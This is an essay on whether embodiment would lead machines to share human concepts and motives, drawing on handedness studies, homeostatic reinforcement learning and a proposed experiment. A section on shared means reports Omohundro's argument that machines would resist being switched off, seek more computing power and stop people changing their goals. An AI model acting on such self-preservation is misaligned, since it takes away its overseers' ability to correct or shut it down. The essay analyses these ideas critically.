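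Shapiro's conceptualization thesis can be tested within one species by comparing people who use their bodies differently. The psychologist Daniel Casasanto made such a comparison in a 2009 experiment with right-handers and left-handers. Participants read about a cartoon character who loved one animal and disliked another, then drew the good animal in one box and the bad animal in the other. When the boxes were side by side, about two thirds of right-handers put the good animal on the right, and about three quarters of left-handers put it on the left. When one box was above the other, both groups tended to put the good animal on top. English idioms connect "right" with good things, so language can't explain what the left-handers did. Casasanto proposes that people associate good things with the side on which they act more easily.

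In 2011 he and Evangelia Chrysikou studied right-handed people who had lost the use of one hand after a stroke. Those who could no longer use their right hand tended to put the good animal on the left, as left-handers do. Healthy right-handers also tended to do this after handling dominoes for about 12 minutes with a bulky ski glove on their right hand. Natural left-handers differ from right-handers in more than how they use their hands, but these results suggest that hand use itself affects the choice. The stroke study was small.

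Other researchers have reproduced the basic association, but not under all conditions. In 2012 Irmgard de la Vega and colleagues asked people to classify words as positive or negative by pressing a left or right key. People responded to positive words faster with their dominant hand and to negative words faster with their other hand. When right-handers only had to decide whether a string of letters was a real word, the effect disappeared.

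The association therefore seems real but limited. Left- and right-handers agree about what goodness is and differ only in which side they associate with it. In Rey's terms, they have the same concept but slightly different conceptions. The association is also unlikely to be a deep part of how people think if wearing a glove for a few minutes can reverse it.

### Which concepts should converge

Learners are most likely to share a concept if several senses can detect what it refers to and many tasks require it. Solid objects meet both conditions, because an animal can detect a rock by sight, touch or echo and has to avoid it whether the animal walks, swims or flies. Learners should also form similar concepts of causes because, under the assumptions of Richens and Everitt's theorem, a sufficiently adaptable agent must have learned what causes what. Approximate quantity is useful to any animal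 that has to choose between more food and less, but exact large numbers depend on number words, which a robot would probably learn from us.

Concepts that describe how a body fits its surroundings should vary more. What counts as heavy depends on strength, and what counts as graspable depends on the hand. π0.7 could transfer its shirt-folding skill to a new robot, but that robot also had arms and grippers. Concepts that rely on one sense should vary too, because a learner that can't detect colour can't learn "red" from its own experience.

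Some of these differences follow a common rule. In a 1984 study, William Warren asked short and tall men which steps they could climb without using their hands. The tall men accepted higher steps, but both groups set the limit at about 88% of their leg length. A robot with short legs might form the same concept of a climbable step but apply it only to lower steps. A robot on wheels would have little use for the concept, except to predict where people can go.

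## Whether a machine with a body would acquire human motives and limits

A robot could learn which steps people can climb and still not mind falling down them. If the convergence claim also holds for motives, a machine that lived in a body would come to want, fear and value much the same things as people, and to think in similar ways.

The argument that a body would give a machine human motives starts from the machine's physical needs and limits. It has to find more energy before it runs out, watch for danger because its parts wear out and break, and choose what to do because it can be in only one place at a time. On this argument, a mind that learned under these conditions for long enough should become careful, set priorities, and perhaps value rest, safety and help from others. *Embodiment is Not a Hurdle to AGI*, a short post on the forum LessWrong, adds that a body keeps a mind's experience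 and power on a scale that people can understand, because even moving a cup takes nerve signals, muscles and time. The post offers no evidence, and limited power wouldn't by itself give a machine human motives, since a tiger's power is also on a scale we can understand and tigers still sometimes eat people.

### Griffiths's three limits

Griffiths (2020), in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, explains much of human thinking as a response to limits on time, computation and communication.

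A human life lasts less than a million hours, and someone who needed thousands of examples to recognise a tiger would die before seeing them all. People therefore have to learn from little data, which works only if they start with expectations, called inductive biases, that point toward the right answer. The length of a life also affects how long it makes sense to explore. Trying a new restaurant is more useful to someone who will live in the town for ten years than to someone who leaves tomorrow, and the same reasoning may explain why children explore more than adults.

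Each person also has only one brain, so people break large problems into smaller ones. It takes at most 20 moves to solve a Rubik's cube from any position, but the shortest solutions follow so little pattern that a computer has to store them in an enormous table. The fastest human solvers need about 50 moves. Their methods fit in a booklet and have intermediate aims, such as finishing one side. A solver with unlimited computing power wouldn't need those aims. Because thinking has a cost, a sensible person does the amount of thinking that maximises:

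expected value of the decision − cost of the thinking

If another hour of comparing flats would improve the choice by 2 points but the lost time would be worth 3 points, it is rational to stop. Some decisions that look careless may therefore be a good use of a limited brain.

Finally, nobody can copy the contents of their brain into someone else's. People teach, talk, write and found scientific journals partly to get around this limit. Griffiths remarks that being eaten by a tiger might not be so bad for an intelligent system that could first send what it had learned to another copy of itself.

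This is a convincing account of why these habits are useful, but it can't fully explain the human mind. As Griffiths says, the same limits apply to all animals. A goldfish has a short life, one brain and no way to copy its memories, yet goldfish haven't built institutions for sharing knowledge. A robot with all three limits might not think like a human either.

### Which limits a robot would share

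According to Griffiths, a machine faces all three limits at once only if it has to work by itself, in real time, on many kinds of task. His example is a space probe with little power and a slow connection to Earth. A household robot with a good internet connection would not face all three.

| Limit | Person | Space probe | Connected household robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learns only from its own lifetime | mostly | yes, after launch | no, it can pool experience |
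| Has only one brain or computer | yes | yes | no, it can use a data centre |
| Can't copy its memories | yes | nearly, because the connection is slow | no |
| Must act before it is too late | yes | yes | yes, unless it can stop safely |
| Is in one place at a time | yes | yes | true of each body, but not of the fleet |
| Needs energy | yes | yes | yes |
| Can suffer permanent injury or death | yes | yes | no, if people repair it and keep a backup |

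The last row matters most for motives. Suppose a job carries a 1% chance of death each day. A person who did it every day would have less than a 3% chance of surviving the year (0.99³⁶⁵), and good reason to be afraid. A robot that saved its memory every night would lose its body and at most one day of experience. Its owner might worry about the price of the body, but the robot would have little reason to treat the accident as people treat death. The owner could also switch the robot off for a month without making it hungry or lonely.

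Engineers could build a robot with no backup and no way to share what it learns. Its limits would then be much more like ours, but they would come from the engineers' decision rather than from having a body.

### Machines with something to lose

Some researchers want to build machines with goals of their own. Man and Damasio (2019), in *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, object that defining intelligence as the ability to achieve goals leaves open whose goals they are. A living thing has its own goal of staying alive, which it pursues through homeostasis, the regulation of internal states such as temperature within safe limits. Man and Damasio regard feelings as the mind's expression of how well this regulation is going. They suggest that a machine that had to keep itself intact might acquire something equivalent to feelings, and so begin to care about what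 it does. They would build it from soft materials, and they cite research on electronic skin that can locate damage. *NeuroAI and Beyond* similarly suggests that sensing pain and pleasure could be a basis for artificial emotions.

*Need is All You Need* (Man, Damasio and Neven, 2022) later tested a small part of the idea by training a neural network to recognise handwritten digits, some of which could change how fast it learned. The digits 5 to 9 raised its learning rate and 0 to 4 lowered it. At regular intervals the network could accept or refuse the change, depending on which rate would have made it more accurate on recent examples. If it misread a digit, it could end up with a worse learning rate and make more mistakes.

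Man and colleagues then repeatedly swapped the labels of two digits, so that what the network had learned became wrong. Without swaps, an ordinary network with a fixed learning rate did slightly better. With a swap about every 100 digits, the ordinary network ended up doing little better than guessing, while the other one kept improving.

Regulating itself clearly helped the network when its surroundings changed quickly, but it is less clear whether having something to lose helped. The team compared the network only with ones whose learning rates were fixed or changed randomly. A program that tried a slightly higher and a slightly lower learning rate and kept the better one might have done just as well. The network also had no body, so this kind of vulnerability doesn't require one.

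### Rewards based on internal balance

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, show mathematically how a need can produce a motive. Each internal state has an ideal level, called a set point. The drive measures how far the animal is from its set points, and an action's reward is the amount by which it reduces the drive. A simple version with one internal state is:

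drive = (ideal level − actual level)²

reward = drive before − drive after

Suppose a simulated animal's ideal energy level is 10, its actual level is 4, and each meal adds 4.

| Meal | Energy | Drive | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 → 8 | 36 → 4 | 32 |
| Second | 8 → 12 | 4 → 4 | 0 |
| Third | 12 → 16 | 4 → 36 | −32 |

This animal has no reason to eat a second meal, and a third would be a punishment, whereas a program that got the same reward for every meal would keep eating forever.

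The same arithmetic makes the animal avoid risks and mind a loss more than it values an equal gain, as people also tend to do. When its energy is at 4, a certain snack of 2 units brings a reward of 20. A coin toss for 4 units or nothing brings 32 or 0, an average of 16, so the animal prefers the certain snack. Losing 2 units brings a penalty of 28, which is larger than the reward of 20 for gaining 2. Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025) point out this similarity to people in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*.

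Keramati and Gutkin also prove that such an agent must be impatient, preferring earlier rewards to later ones, to keep its balance. Without this preference, raising energy from 4 to 8 would earn the same total reward whether the agent went straight there or first let its energy drop to 2 (−28 + 60 = 32), although the detour is more dangerous.

These results are the best support for the view that bodily needs lead to human habits. But they depend on the shape of the drive, which the designer chooses. If the drive were the distance from the ideal level, without squaring, the animal would have no preference between the snack and the coin toss, and a loss would count as much as an equal gain. Keramati and Gutkin choose a shape that reproduces known animal behaviour, so it isn't surprising that their agents behave like animals.

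People are also not very good at keeping their bodies in balance. During peer review at eLife, one reviewer of Keramati and Gutkin's model objected that people overeat and take drugs. Keramati and Gutkin answer that the brain judges food partly by taste, before the body has absorbed it, so very tasty food can seem to meet a need better than it does. That is plausible for overeating, and a later version of the model covers cocaine addiction. But the theory is harder to test if it can explain both balance and imbalance.

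### What agents with needs have done

In *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning*, Yoshida, Arikawa and colleagues (2024) gave a simulated four-legged animal two nutrients to keep in balance. Red food supplied one and blue food the other, and the animal died if either level strayed too far. The researchers chose these needs and rewarded the animal for meeting them, with small penalties for poor posture and wasted effort. The animal learned to control its eight joints and forage, and over long periods the amounts it ate followed patterns that biologists have measured in real animals. The pattern depended on the metabolism the researchers had given it.

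Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, tested whether agents with needs would help each other. Their starting point was an experiment in which capuchin monkeys shared food through a mesh. In the simulation, one agent had food and its partner could eat only if the first agent passed some over. When the first agent's reward depended only on its own energy, it hardly ever shared. Showing it how hungry its partner was made no difference. It learned to share only when its partner's need counted partly as its own:

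total drive = own drive + 0.5 × partner's drive

In one version, the first agent had to work out its partner's need from outward signs. The pair survived for about 350 steps when the agent could only infer the need, and for 2,600 to 2,800 steps when it also shared the need.

The partner in that version had nothing to give in return. In another version, both agents could move around and find food, and either could have an accident that left it unable to move until the other fed it. Each had something to gain from a helpful partner, but agents whose only goal was to maintain their own energy still didn't learn to help. These agents were very simple, though, and people have much longer to learn whom they can rely on.

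Having similar bodies did help an agent tell when its partner was hungry. The agent learned how its own energy level showed in its outward expression, then used this to interpret its partner's expression. This worked because both agents expressed hunger in the same way. A robot with a body like ours might understand us better for the same reason, without caring more about us.

Curiosity is another human motive that might come from having to survive. Horibe and Yoshida (2024), in *Emergence of Implicit World Models from Mortal Agents*, suggest that curiosity could emerge in agents that learn to avoid death, but they report no experiments. Yoshida and colleagues cite one study with a real robot in their 2025 review, but nearly all the research on agents with needs uses simulation, so needs can evidently shape behaviour without a physical body.

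### What people are born wanting

Experience can teach an agent how to reach a set point, but the set point itself has to come from something else. In people, much of it comes from evolution. Newborns like sweet tastes before they could have learned that sugar is useful. Evolution also affects which fears an animal learns easily. In a 1990 study, Michael Cook and Susan Mineka showed laboratory-raised rhesus monkeys edited videos in which another monkey seemed to fear either snakes or flowers. The monkeys learned to fear snakes but not flowers, although the videos gave the same kind of evidence about both. A robot that had operated in the same laboratory from the start would have no such tendency unless someone gave it one.

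Some of the strongest human motives do little to keep the body in good condition. Parents go hungry to feed their children, and people risk injury for love or status. Evolution favoured these motives because they helped our ancestors leave descendants. Nothing comparable would lead a robot that needs only electricity and spare parts to acquire them.

A defender of the convergence claim can reply that evolution was also a kind of learning under bodily limits. Griffiths compares it to pre-training, the general training a model gets before learning a particular job. Engineers could imitate evolution with two nested processes. In the inner one, each learner has a short life to master some tasks. In the outer one, a program adjusts learners' starting settings so that later learners do better. This might work, but it changes the claim, because the motives would come from many generations of selection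 rather than from one machine's experience. To get anything like parental love, the engineers would probably also have to include parents and offspring.

Another possible reply is that social motives work like hunger. A review by Yoshida and colleagues cites evidence that the brain regulates social contact much as it regulates eating and drinking. An engineer could therefore give a robot a set point for social contact. The robot would then seek company because of the engineer's choice, not because of anything it had learned from having a body.

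### Shared means and different ends

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a more general reason for doubt in his 2012 paper "The Superintelligent Will". His orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. A machine could be far more intelligent than we are and still want only to make paper clips. If he is right, a machine won't share our values just because it is intelligent enough to understand them.

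But the thesis doesn't refute the convergence claim, because it is about which minds are possible, while the convergence claim is about what minds formed in a certain way tend to be like. Houses can have roofs of almost any shape, but those in snowy places often have steep ones. The defender still has to show that having a body similarly makes some values more likely. The simulated agents give some evidence that it encourages caution, but not that it encourages kindness.

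In "The Basic AI Drives" (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that machines with very different goals would have reasons to do some of the same things. A robot whose only goal is to win at chess can't win if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent that. It also has reasons to get more computing power and to stop people from changing its goal. If Omohundro is right, many machines will try to preserve themselves, whether or not they have bodies.

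A robot built to play chess may want to survive, but only so that it can play. It would accept its own destruction if a copy could play better, whereas most people would not accept death even if a copy could do their job. Wanting the same things can also cause conflict, as when two drivers want the last parking space. A robot that needs electricity and repairs does have a reason to cooperate with the people who provide them as long as it depends on them, but it need not share their values.

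Man and Damasio's machine would be more like an animal, because it would pursue its own survival as an end. Man and colleagues recognise that robots designed to preserve themselves could be dangerous. Their answer, from the 2019 proposal, is to give the machines more feelings, so that they can understand others' self-interest and have empathy. Yoshida and Man's results suggest that understanding alone would not be enough, since an agent that could see its partner's hunger still kept the food.

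### Resemblance through imitation

Suppose a household robot moves carefully near the stairs, says it is tired when its battery is low, and hesitates before giving something away. If it is built like the robots of 2026, it may be copying human caution without having any reason of its own to be careful, so its behavior is weaker evidence for the convergence claim than it seems. Such a robot learned to talk from the writing of people who get tired, and to move from recordings of people who try not to fall. GEN-1 and DYNA-2, for example, learned mostly from recordings of people using their hands.

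Bostrom suggested that a machine made from a human template, such as a detailed copy of someone's brain, might inherit that person's motives. Training on human data is a much looser form of copying, but it could have some of the same effect, whether the machine is a chatbot or a robot.

If today's robots lack human motives, that isn't strong evidence against the convergence claim either. Ambi's package sorters have years of experience of their own, but people supply their electricity and replace their worn parts, so they have no occasion to learn about scarcity. Even a successful Cog would not have settled the matter, because its builders meant it to learn partly by imitating people.

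### An experiment to separate the explanations

No published study separates the effects of a body from those of imitation. One that did would need eight groups of learners, covering every combination of three differences:

- Body: half the learners are physical robots, and half are software agents that work with files.
- Human data: half start from a model trained on people's writing and videos, and half start without one and never see a person demonstrate anything.
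- Memory: half have only their own memories and lose them if they are destroyed, and half pool their memories and keep backups.

All the learners would use the same learning method and get the same total hours of experience. Each would have a store of energy that runs down and would be rewarded for keeping it near a set point. The drive should be the distance from the set point rather than its square, because squaring would build in the dislike of risk that the experiment is meant to detect.

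The tests should not involve language, and the choices should be new to the learners. They should measure whether the learner prefers a guaranteed reward to a gamble with the same average reward, whether it waits for a larger reward, whether it feeds a stranger when doing so leaves it worse off, and whether it protects itself less when a copy of it exists. People and crows should face similar choices where possible, because a habit that crows share is not specifically human.

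| Where human-like choices appear | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Only in learners that started with human data, with or without a body | Imitation |
| In robots, including those without human data, but not in software agents | The physical body |
| In all eight groups | The need for energy, or the learning method |
| Only in learners with separate memories and no backup | The limits that Griffiths describes |

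The experiment would be expensive. Ten robots that share one memory count as one learner, so ten independent results per group would require ten fleets of ten. The physical half of the experiment would need 220 robots, with 200 in the two groups that pool their memories and 20 in the two that don't. Each fleet would have to run for only a tenth as long as a single robot, so that it had no more total experience.

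The groups without human data are a harder problem because they might never become capable enough to have anything like a human way of thinking, and people would still have designed their rooms and rewards. But a learner doesn't need to be very capable to make choices about risk, delay and sharing, and simulated animals like Yoshida's could already face such choices. An easy first step would be to raise two groups of these animals, one whose members lose everything they have learned when they die and one whose members get it back from a backup. If the second group is just as cautious as the first, the permanence of death has less to do with caution than proponents of the argument from bodily limits assume.
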